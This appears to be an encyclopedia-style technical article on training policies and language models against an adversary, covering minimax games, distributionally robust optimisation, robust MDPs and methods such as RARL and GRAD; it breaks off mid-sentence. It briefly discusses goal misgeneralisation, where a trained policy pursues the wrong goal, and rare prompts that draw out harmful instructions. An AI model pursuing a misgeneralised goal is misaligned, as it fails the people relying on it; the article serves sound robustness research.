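# Training policies and language models against an adversary: zero-sum games for robustness to distribution shift

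## Background: training as a game against an adversary

Training against an adversary is a family of machine learning methods that prepare a model for situations that were rare during its training. The methods involve two learners: the model intended for use, such as a robot controller, a maze-running agent or a language model, and an adversary that chooses the situations in which the model practises. The adversary earns more the worse the model does. Because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, this is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928. The theory describes what training would achieve if both learners played perfectly, but real learners play imperfectly.

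### Policies, rewards and the training distribution

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying the program's goal while leaving open how it should behave. The designer expresses the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to the consequences of each action. The program behaves according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. In a maze, the actions are steps. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the reward is a score for that response. When an attempt takes many steps, the goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

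A task is one fully specified situation, such as a particular maze layout or a prompt with its scoring rule. The training distribution determines how often each task comes up. Ordinary training optimises the policy for expected reward, which is its average reward over that distribution. When a simulator generates the tasks at random from a fixed distribution, practitioners call the method domain randomisation.

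### Why a good average leaves rare tasks unprotected

Each task contributes to the average reward in proportion to its frequency. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tasks that make up a share α of training can change the average by at most α, however badly the policy does on them. In practice, training stops within some tolerance ε of the optimum. So if α is no larger than ε, a policy that fails on all of these rare tasks can still be within ε of the optimum.

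*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this argument as a theorem about goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in new situations but applies them to the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour in most training mazes, and differ only in the few distinguishing mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If distinguishing mazes make up a share of training no greater than ε, then some policy that is near-optimal in training heads for the corner in deployment. If they make up a share β of deployment mazes, and pursuing the wrong goal in them can reduce reward by more than C, that policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by more than βC. The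 theorem shows only that training could return such a policy. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases, which the theorem does not model.

The experiments suggest that it often does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze environments, varied the share of telling mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the resulting policies only on telling mazes. In two of the environments, domain randomisation produced policies with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. They also cite an earlier experiment with a modified video game in which 2% was enough, so there is no general threshold. Much longer training helped slightly in the one environment for which they report it, as one would expect if longer training means a smaller ε. When an adversary selected the mazes, it usually picked telling mazes more often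 than they occurred in the underlying distribution, and the policy then learned the right goal at shares where domain randomisation had failed.

Rare failures matter for language models because deployed models handle so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. It also reports that many prompts a model nearly always refuses will occasionally draw out harmful instructions if sampled often enough. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times. This holds even if the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. A distribution shift, meaning a change in how often situations occur between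 training and use, can make the failure more frequent. The one-in-a-million query may become one in a hundred because users or attackers have found it.

### The two-player form

Write J(π, q) for the expected reward of policy π when tasks come from distribution q. Ordinary training fixes q and maximises over π. The adversarial form leaves q to a second player:

max over π of min over q of J(π, q)

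This objective selects the policy whose reward on its worst task distribution is highest. J is a weighted average of the rewards on single tasks, so an unrestricted adversary can minimise it by putting all the weight on the policy's worst task, and the objective becomes the reward on that task. The adversary still needs distributions, because if it always played one task, it would soon face a policy specialised for that task.

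*A Game-Theoretic Perspective of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to connect separate lines of research. Its adversary can move the task distribution only a limited distance from the one used in training. The game reduces to ordinary learning over several tasks when that limit is zero, and becomes robust learning when it is positive. The literature uses two sets of terms for the same concepts. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) pairs the "policy", "reward" and "agent" of reinforcement learning with the "strategy", "utility" and "player" of game theory.

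### An example with two policies and two tasks

Suppose training can produce just two policies, A and B, and there are two tasks. The policy cannot tell the tasks apart, so it cannot act like A on one and like B on the other.

| Policy | Reward on task 1 | Reward on task 2 | Average with 90% task 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| A one third of the time, B otherwise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

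If task 1 makes up 90% of training, maximising the average selects A, which averages 0.92 to B's 0.44. But if the policy is then used mostly on task 2, A averages little more than 0.2. Of the two single policies, B has the better worst case, 0.4.

Choosing between A and B at random can give a better worst case than always playing either one. A policy that plays A with probability p earns 0.4 + 0.6p on task 1 and 0.8 − 0.6p on task 2. Raising p increases the first amount and decreases the second, so the worst case is best when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 0.6. If the adversary plays task 1 with probability q, A earns 0.2 + 0.8q and B earns 0.8 − 0.4q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 0.6. The policy can therefore guarantee itself 0.6, and the adversary can hold it to 0.6, so the value of the game is 0.6.

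A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. In the table, A is the policy's best response to the 90% distribution, and task 2 is the adversary's best response to A. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in the table is an equilibrium. If the policy plays A, the adversary moves to task 2, the policy switches to B, the adversary returns to task 1, and the policy returns to A. The only equilibrium is mixed. The policy plays A one third of the time, and the adversary puts equal weight on the two tasks.

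Exploitability measures how far a policy's payoff falls below the value of the game when its opponent plays a best response. It is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and zero for the mixture. Schmid averages this shortfall over both players, but only the policy's own shortfall matters for training a model. The measure is severe and coarse. Schmid notes that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

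The guarantee in this example also has a drawback. If use resembles training, with 90% task 1, the mixture earns 0.60 where A would have earned 0.92. The mixture does better than A only when task 1 makes up less than half of what the policy encounters, so someone confident of the 90% figure has no reason to choose the mixture.

The adversary's equilibrium distribution, the even split, does not by itself single out the robust policy. Against it, A, B and every mixture of the two earn the same 0.6, so a designer who worked out that distribution in advance and trained on it alone could well end up with A, whose worst case is 0.2. In the game, the policy stays at the equilibrium mixture because the adversary would respond to any departure from it.

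### The minimax theorem

Without randomisation, the order of moves matters. If the policy has to commit itself first and the adversary replies, the best it can secure is 0.4, with B. If the adversary commits itself to one task first and the policy replies, the policy gets at least 0.8. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so in any zero-sum game the max-min is at most the min-max. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that when each player has finitely many options and may randomise over them, the two are equal:

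max over π of min over q of J(π, q) = min over q of max over π of J(π, q)

Here π and q range over all mixtures. The common amount is the value of the game, which is 0.6 in the example. Von Neumann later wrote that without the theorem "there could be no theory of games" (quoted in Schmid).

Randomising works because it lets a player choose points between isolated options. A and B alone offer the reward pairs (1.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8). Mixtures offer every point on the line between them, including (0.6, 0.6), and expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a more general version without explicit randomisation. This version requires each player to choose from a closed, bounded and convex set (one that contains every point between any two of its members). The payoff must be continuous, concave in the maximising player's choice and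 convex in the minimising player's choice, and must also meet a mild condition on slopes. Concave means, roughly, that a compromise between two choices is never worse for the maximiser than the average of their payoffs; convex means the same for the minimiser. A linear payoff is both concave and convex.

A small game shows what goes wrong when the theorem's conditions fail. One player picks x between −1 and 1 to make (x − y)² small, and the other picks y from the same range to make it large. If x is chosen first, the safest choice is 0, the opponent answers with 1 or −1, and the result is 1. If y is chosen first, the opponent matches it and the result is 0. Because the result depends on the order, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires the payoff to be concave in y, the maximising player's choice, and this payoff is convex in y. Mixing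 gives the game an equilibrium. If y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is x² + 1, which is at least 1 for every x.

Orabona notes that a player can announce an equilibrium mixture in advance and lose nothing in expectation. The player must still hide the outcome of the draw. If the adversary could see whether A or B had been drawn before choosing the task, it would reduce the one-third mixture's expected payoff to 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 that B guarantees alone. A system that draws once and then lets attackers probe it for as long as they like reveals the outcome.

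In a task with many steps, the probability of a whole course of play is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the payoff is no longer linear in the policy's choice probabilities, as Ding observes. Max-min still equals min-max in zero-sum Markov games, in which a shared state changes in response to both players' actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) models training against an adversary as such a game and gives the usual condition for an equilibrium to exist, namely finitely many states and actions.

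### Why an equilibrium policy has the best worst case

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not mention worst cases. It says only that neither player wants to move. In a zero-sum game the connection takes a few lines. Let π₀ and q₀ be an equilibrium. Then for every policy π and every distribution q,

J(π, q₀) ≤ J(π₀, q₀) ≤ J(π₀, q)

The inequality on the right means that π₀ earns at least J(π₀, q₀) whatever the adversary does, so J(π₀, q₀) is the worst case of π₀. The worst case of any other policy π is at most what π earns against q₀, which is at most J(π₀, q₀) by the inequality on the left. Therefore, no policy has a better worst case than π₀.

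Conversely, the minimax theorem implies that any policy with the best worst case forms an equilibrium with any distribution against which no policy can earn more than the value of the game. The policy guarantees at least this value and the distribution allows at most this value, so the pair earns exactly the value and neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. It follows that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and that combining a policy from one equilibrium with the adversary's distribution from another also gives an equilibrium.

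The proof depends on the game being zero-sum because it takes the adversary's best response to be the worst case for the policy. This is true only if the adversary's sole aim is to minimize the policy's payoff. If there is a third player, or the adversary also has another objective, an equilibrium policy may have a poor worst case.

### The choices a designer faces

In practice, someone has to design the game. The designer first decides what the adversary may vary, such as the proportions of existing data, the layout of a maze, or the forces acting on a robot. A worst case over everything imaginable is useless, so the designer restricts the adversary to an ambiguity set, the collection of distributions or environments from which it may choose. The designer then chooses the adversary's payoff. Rewarding the adversary when the policy's reward is low can lead it to pose impossible tasks. A common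 alternative is to reward it for regret, the gap between the policy's reward on a task and the reward the best policy for that task would get.

For a language model, the adversary may adjust the mix of tasks during training, choose the objective by which the model is scored, or be a second language model that writes hostile prompts. Whatever form the adversary takes, the two learners have to converge. In the example, players who simply respond to each other's last move cycle endlessly from A to task 2 to B to task 1. With neural networks, the payoff is generally neither concave nor convex in the parameters being trained, so the theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Where there are several equilibria, their policies have the same worst-case payoff but may differ considerably on other tasks, and the training method determines which policy the designer gets.

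Measuring a trained policy's exploitability requires a best response to it, which nobody can compute exactly for a large model. Instead, researchers usually freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it. An imperfect adversary misses some weaknesses, so this method gives a lower bound on exploitability.

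## Choosing what the adversary may change: data distributions and environment dynamics

The ambiguity set that restricts the adversary can apply to data, where the adversary changes how often each example or prompt appears, or to the environment's dynamics, where it changes what happens after each action. The theory for data is simpler, and the theory for dynamics applies it at every step of a task.

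### The distributionally robust objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. A loss is a penalty, such as one minus the reward, so the policy now minimises and the adversary maximises:

min over π of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(π, z)]

Here z is a single outcome, such as a prompt, ℓ(π, z) is the policy's loss on it, and U is the ambiguity set. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between ordinary training and robust optimisation. If U contains a single distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary training, which minimises average loss. If the adversary may pick any one outcome from a set,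 regardless of its probability, DRO becomes robust optimisation, which can be too conservative for practical use.

Most sets used in machine learning contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution P, usually the training data. One reason to use such a set is that the training data are a finite sample and may misrepresent their source. If that is the only concern, the radius can shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem eventually becomes ordinary training on the true distribution. But more training data do not bring the training distribution closer to the one encountered in use, so a designer who worries about distribution shift has to keep the radius above zero and justify its size with knowledge from outside the data.

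### Ambiguity sets compared

Suppose that 95% of a model's training prompts are easy, with a loss of 0.1, and 5% are hard, with a loss of 0.9. The average loss is 0.14. If the share of hard prompts rises to 20%, the average loss rises to 0.26. The table shows how large each common ambiguity set must be for the adversary to make this shift. Here s is Q(z)/P(z), the factor by which the adversary scales the probability of outcome z.

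| Ambiguity set | What the designer limits | Radius that permits 20% hard prompts | Can the adversary add outcomes absent from P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average of s log s under P | 0.14 nats | No |
| Pearson χ² | Average of (s − 1)² under P | 0.47 | No |
| Total variation | Largest change in any event's probability | 0.15 | Yes, unless the designer forbids it |
| Wasserstein | Probability moved times distance moved | 0.15 times the distance between an easy and a hard prompt | Yes, at a cost that grows with distance |
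| Fixed groups | Only the groups' weights may change | No radius: any share is possible | No |

KL divergence, Pearson χ² and total variation are all f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average under P of f(s), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so it is zero when the adversary changes nothing. The choice of f determines which changes increase the divergence most. For the χ² set, a formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues implies that the worst case exceeds the average by at most the square root of the radius times the variance of the loss. In the example, the variance is 0.0304 and the bound is 0.12, which equals the gap between the average of 0.14 and the worst case of 0.26. Training against this adversary therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the spread of losses.

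A designer can also cap s directly. If no prompt may become more than four times as likely as in training, the adversary does best by concentrating on the quarter of the prompts with the highest loss. The worst case is then the average loss over that quarter, which is again 0.26. In finance and control, this average over the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value at risk.

The last column of the table matters most when deployment brings cases that were absent from training. An earlier review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), calls it "popping" when an outcome with zero probability under P receives positive probability in the worst case. Popping is impossible in a set defined by KL(Q‖P), because this divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any outcome that has zero probability under P. With KL(P‖Q) instead and the same radius of 0.14,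 the adversary can shift about 13% of the weight to prompts that never occurred in training.

Wasserstein sets start from a distance between outcomes. If P is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance to Q is the least work needed to reshape the pile into Q, counting the amount of sand times how far it travels. The adversary can thus replace a training example with a similar one that the model handles worse. The worst-case expected loss over a set of radius r is

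inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E_P[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ × distance(z′, z) ) ] }

The adversary replaces each training example z with the most damaging nearby z′, subject to a penalty of λ per unit of distance between them. When the radius is zero, training minimises the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two outcomes, the adversary can put all the probability on any single outcome, so the problem becomes worst-case optimisation.

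*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared worst-case distributions in a problem with uncertain demand. The Wasserstein set produced plausible demand curves, while an f-divergence set produced distributions with gaps in them. This advantage depends on having a meaningful distance, as physical quantities such as demand or mass do. It is much less clear which distance to use for prompts, since changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

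Group DRO avoids distances and radii altogether. The designer divides the data into a fixed list of groups, and the adversary chooses only the groups' weights. The worst case is then simply the largest group loss:

min over π of max over groups g of E[ℓ(π, z) | z in g]

In the example this is 0.9. A group's size in training has no effect on the objective, so a group with 0.01% of the data counts as much as one with 95%. This protects small groups, but a few mislabelled or unsolvable examples can dominate training if they form their own group. The adversary also can't change the proportions within a group, so a severe failure on a tenth of the hard prompts would be averaged with the results on the rest, whereas a KL adversary could give those prompts extra weight. A later section covers group DRO for language models, where the groups are tasks or types of text.

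### The worst case in a KL ball

Finding the worst distribution looks like a search over infinitely many candidates. For a KL ball it reduces to a search over one number:

max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] = inf over λ > 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λρ }

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive this by rewriting the problem in terms of the ratio s, which makes it convex, and attaching a multiplier λ to the constraint. For bounded losses there is a shorter proof that begins with a guess at the worst distribution. For any λ > 0, let

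Q_λ(z) = P(z) exp(ℓ(z)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]

Taking the logarithm of Q_λ/P and averaging it under any other distribution Q gives the identity

E_Q[ℓ] = λ log Z + λ KL(Q‖P) − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ)

If Q lies in the ball, the middle term is at most λρ. The last term is at most zero because KL divergence is nonnegative. So E_Q[ℓ] is at most λ log Z + λρ for every λ > 0. The bound is exact when Q = Q_λ and KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, Q_λ moves continuously from P towards the outcomes with the highest loss, so some λ gives KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ unless the ball is large enough to contain a distribution that puts all its probability on those outcomes. If the ball is that large, the bound approaches its infimum, the largest loss, as λ goes to zero.

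The proof also shows that the adversary reweights the data so that Q is proportional to P exp(ℓ/λ). *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which applies DRO to decisions under limited attention, calls this exponential tilting. The parameter λ sets the adversary's penalty for departing from P. When the radius is small, λ is large and the weights barely change. Every outcome with positive probability under P keeps positive probability under Q.

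In the example, moving from 5% to 20% hard prompts multiplies the odds of a hard prompt by 4.75, from 1:19 to 1:4. Tilting multiplies the odds by exp(0.8/λ), where 0.8 is the difference between the two losses, so λ ≈ 0.51. The first term of the formula is then about 0.19 and the second about 0.07, for a total of 0.26.

The formula removes the second player from training. The designer minimises a single expression over both the policy's parameters and λ, and can estimate it from ordinary training data. Kuhn and colleagues prove a general version for other f-divergences, with a different function in place of the exponential. The drawback of the exponential is that the worst-case expected loss can be infinite. Hu and Hong show that this happens for every positive radius if the loss has a heavy tail under P, meaning that extreme losses are not rare enough. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem,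 but unbounded losses, such as financial ones, may not.

### What a larger set costs

Larger radii give the adversary more hard prompts to work with:

| KL radius (nats) | Largest share of hard prompts | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.14 | 20% | 0.26 |
| 0.83 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3.00 or more | 100% | 0.90 |

Suppose training could also produce a cautious model with a loss of 0.3 on every prompt. At a radius of 0.14 the original model is still preferable, because its worst-case loss is 0.26. The two models have equal loss when 25% of prompts are hard, which the adversary can reach at a radius of about 0.23. Beyond that radius, robust training selects the cautious model. Group DRO also selects it, because its worst-group loss is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the original. If use then resembles training, the cautious model's average loss is 0.30,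 more than double the original model's 0.14.

The formula does not determine the radius, and Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines for choosing it, except that when outcomes take finitely many values, one can build a statistical confidence region from data. Such a region accounts for sampling error but not for a change in who uses the model. A designer may do better to start from a concrete shift, such as hard prompts becoming four times as common, and compute the smallest radius that includes it.

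The guarantee also covers only distributions in the set. With a radius of 0.14, the original model's expected loss is at most 0.26 for every distribution in the ball, but if hard prompts reach 40%, the loss is 0.42. New kinds of prompt are outside every ball of this type, so increasing the radius would not have brought them into training. If a fifth of the prompts in use are of a new kind and the model fails on all of them, with a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.31 even if the remaining prompts keep their training proportions. The bound also assumes that ℓ measures what the designer cares about, since this adversary changes only how often prompts occur. A later section gives it control of the objective.

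### Robust Markov decision processes

In tasks that involve a sequence of actions, a shift can change what those actions do. A robot may meet a slippery floor, or a motor may respond more weakly than in the simulator. The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′|s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from an ambiguity set. Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both from 2005, are the usual starting points.

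Let V(s) be the largest total reward that the policy can guarantee from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which values a state by the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and expected value of what follows. The minimum lets the adversary pick the least favourable next-state probabilities in U(s, a), the ambiguity set for that state and action. This minimization is itself a DRO problem, with V as the reward. For a KL ball, the minimum equals the largest value, over λ > 0, of −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ, which is the earlier formula with the signs reversed.

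Value iteration is a standard way to solve the equation. It starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because neither the maximum nor the minimum can enlarge the difference. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ.

All this relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the adversary can choose p independently for each state and action. The ambiguity set is then a product of the sets U(s, a), and the worst case for the complete task splits into a separate minimisation for each state-action pair. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* explains that this allows value iteration and policy iteration to carry over to robust MDPs.

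A rectangular uncertainty set can overstate the risk enough to select a worse policy. For example, a delivery robot might cross an exposed bridge on its way out and again on its way back. An east wind delays it with probability 0.3 on the way out and 0.1 on the way back, and a west wind does the reverse, so the expected number of delays is 0.4 in either wind. A rectangular set that covers both winds also includes a delay probability of 0.3 in both directions, which neither wind produces, so its worst case is 0.6 expected delays. If a sheltered route has a delay probability of 0.25 each way, the robust Bellman equation selects it, even though its 0.5 expected delays are more than the bridge's 0.4 in either wind.

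Dropping the assumption makes the model more realistic but much harder to solve. If one wind governs both crossings, the adversary can't choose the worst probabilities for the outward trip without knowing the robot's route back, so working backwards one state at a time no longer gives the right answer. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best robust policy for a general ambiguity set is strongly NP-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

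One compromise is a weaker condition called s-rectangularity, under which the adversary's choices in different states are independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may share a budget. The adversary then has to divide this budget among the actions without knowing which one the policy will draw, so a randomised policy can be better than any fixed one, as in the game with two policies and two tasks. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, provide a common solution method for a broad class of these problems. Other proposals limit the number of states in which the dynamics may deviate, or tie all the transition probabilities to a few shared factors.

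### How much data robustness requires

A robust policy must do well in environments that the learner never samples, so one might expect it to need more data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer depends on the shape of the ambiguity set. They assumed a simulator of the reference environment that can produce a next state for any state and action on request, and counted the samples needed to come within ε of the best robust value. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary reinforcement learning needs

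SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples. For a total variation set of radius σ the requirement is

SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }

which is never larger. Upper and lower bounds match here, so the result is not a quirk of one algorithm. With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead, and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs about a tenth of the samples.

The learner needs less data partly because the adversary is so strong that good decisions matter less. An adversary with a total variation budget of σ can send the system to its worst state with probability σ at every step. At σ = 0.1, this is almost certain to happen at least once in a run of 100 steps. States that differ greatly in ordinary value then have similar robust values, and a narrow range of values is easier to estimate.

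A χ² set, by contrast, increases the number of samples needed. Shi and colleagues prove that at a radius of about 1 the requirement is of the order of SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), which is 100 times the ordinary amount when γ = 0.99. At very large radii it grows in proportion to the radius, without limit. Both sets come from the same family of divergences, so a designer who picks one for mathematical convenience may greatly change how much data is needed without noticing.

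Those figures are for a method that first estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. Q-learning instead learns the value of each action directly from samples. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gave the first sample-complexity guarantee for a robust method of this kind. Its bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest non-zero transition probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 64. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better analysis or algorithm might give a much lower one. But a robust learner has to know about rare transitions, and these take many samples to observe.

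*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to tasks without discounting, where the goal is to maximize long-run average reward. Its guarantees require a small ambiguity set and uniform ergodicity, which means that the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate, unlike in the case of a robot that can fall over and stay down.

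### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

The results above apply to states that can be listed one by one. A simulated robot has continuous joint angles and velocities, and its designer seldom knows the right ambiguity set for each state. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact minimisation with a second neural network, the adversary. They observed that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the robot. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot's feet meet an extra force. They therefore trained the adversary to push the robot, instead of listing every physical parameter that might differ.

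At each time step of this zero-sum game, both networks observe the state. The policy moves the joints, and the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the body. Training alternates between updating the policy for a number of iterations with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the policy fixed. The limit on the adversary's force corresponds to the radius. At zero force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much force the policy can never complete its task. Pinto and colleagues also warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Alternating updates also have convergence problems, which a later section examines.

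The experiments used six control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversary pushed the pole in a balancing task, the foot of a one-legged hopper, and the torso and both feet of a two-legged "half-cheetah". Both networks were small by later standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The baseline was the same learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, without an adversary. Results in this area vary a great deal with the random starting point, so the researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method. The best policy from each method earned the following rewards when nothing disturbed it:

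| Task | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

Without disturbances, RARL's best policy scored 7% higher than the baseline's on the half-cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but about 1% lower on the swimmer and the hopper. There is no theoretical reason to expect a gain in these conditions, because the baseline is trained on exactly the reward that the test measures. The adversary may have improved learning by pushing the robot into situations it would otherwise have explored too little. The averages over all 50 policies support this explanation. RARL had the higher average on all four tasks for which the paper plots it, including the swimmer and the hopper, and its results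 on the hopper varied much less between runs.

The tests closest to real distribution shift changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training. The half-cheetah trained with a torso mass of 6.36 and was tested with masses from about 3 to 8. RARL policies kept more of their reward than baseline policies as mass or friction moved away from the training values. They also earned more reward for most combinations of mass and friction on the hopper and the half-cheetah. Pinto and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, and the RARL policies again did better.

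During training, the adversary could only apply forces at a few points on the robot's body. It could not change mass or friction, so the minimax argument does not cover those changes. The policies' success under them is an empirical finding about these simulated robots. It supports the idea that forces are a useful stand-in for modelling errors, but it does not establish a lower limit on performance for any range of masses.

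### Disturbances linked over time

In some later methods, the adversary alters the actions the policy sends to the motors, and in others it corrupts what the policy observes. Most of these methods limit the size of each disturbance but let the adversary choose it independently at every step. This resembles a rectangular set and has the same weakness. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast one moment and to the northwest the next. A policy that prepares for such winds may be needlessly cautious and still unready for a steady push in one direction.

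Their attacker works under two limits. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, then

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

The first condition is the usual limit on the size of the disturbance. The second limits how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. In most of the experiments, ε̄ was a fifth of ε. Two disturbances of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε.

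Liang and colleagues developed GRAD to train against this attacker. It keeps a growing collection of policies and another of attackers. In each round it plays every policy against every attacker, records the average rewards in a table, and computes an equilibrium of the small game that the table defines. It then trains a new policy against the equilibrium mixture of attackers, trains a new attacker against the equilibrium mixture of policies, and adds both to the collections. A policy must therefore cope with earlier attackers as well as the latest one, which RARL's alternation does not ensure.

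The researchers compared GRAD with earlier robust methods on five MuJoCo tasks. They trained ten policies per method, reported the one with median robustness, and trained new attackers from scratch against each policy they tested. When disturbances to the observations were linked, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. On the humanoid, the most complex of the five robots, GRAD's reward under attacks on the actions was 40% higher when the disturbances were linked and 17% higher when they were not. It also did better when random actions replaced up to a fifth of the policy's own, a disturbance it had not trained on. Without an attacker, GRAD and the other methods earned comparable rewards.

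Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium in tasks of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof does not apply to the reported policies, because the robots in the experiments have continuous actions and the neural networks trained as best responses may not be optimal. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every round trains new networks on both sides.

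One experiment raises doubts about how such policies are tested. The researchers attacked a policy from an earlier robust method while varying the limit ε̄. The attacks worked well at ε̄ = 0.02, but the policy's reward rose as the limit became looser. This could not happen with a perfect attacker, because a looser limit still permits every attack that a tighter one does. The attackers under looser limits must have missed damaging attacks, so the rewards measured against them were higher than the policy's true worst-case reward.

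## Scoring the adversary by regret instead of low reward

Pinto and colleagues had to cap their adversary's force with a single number, because an adversary with enough force can stop any robot from walking. No similar cap works for mazes, since moving one wall can cut the mouse off from the cheese. Designers can instead let the adversary build impossible mazes but stop rewarding it for them.

### Why low reward leads to impossible tasks

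Suppose a policy earns 1 for reaching a maze's goal and 0 otherwise, and the adversary chooses among three mazes:

| Maze | Policy's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Winding | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimize the policy's reward picks a maze whose goal is walled off. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than others did. In this maze every action leads to a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing another maze. The max-min objective also stops being useful, because every policy has a worst-case reward of 0 and one that never moves scores as well as any other. More generally, max-min never requires a policy to get more reward on any task than the best policy could get on the least rewarding one.

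Regret measures the policy against what is achievable. If b(θ) is the highest reward that any policy can earn on task θ, then

regret(π, θ) = b(θ) − J(π, θ)

An adversary paid in regret picks the winding maze, where the policy has the most to learn. Once the policy masters that maze, its regret there falls to zero and the adversary moves on. The policy's aim becomes
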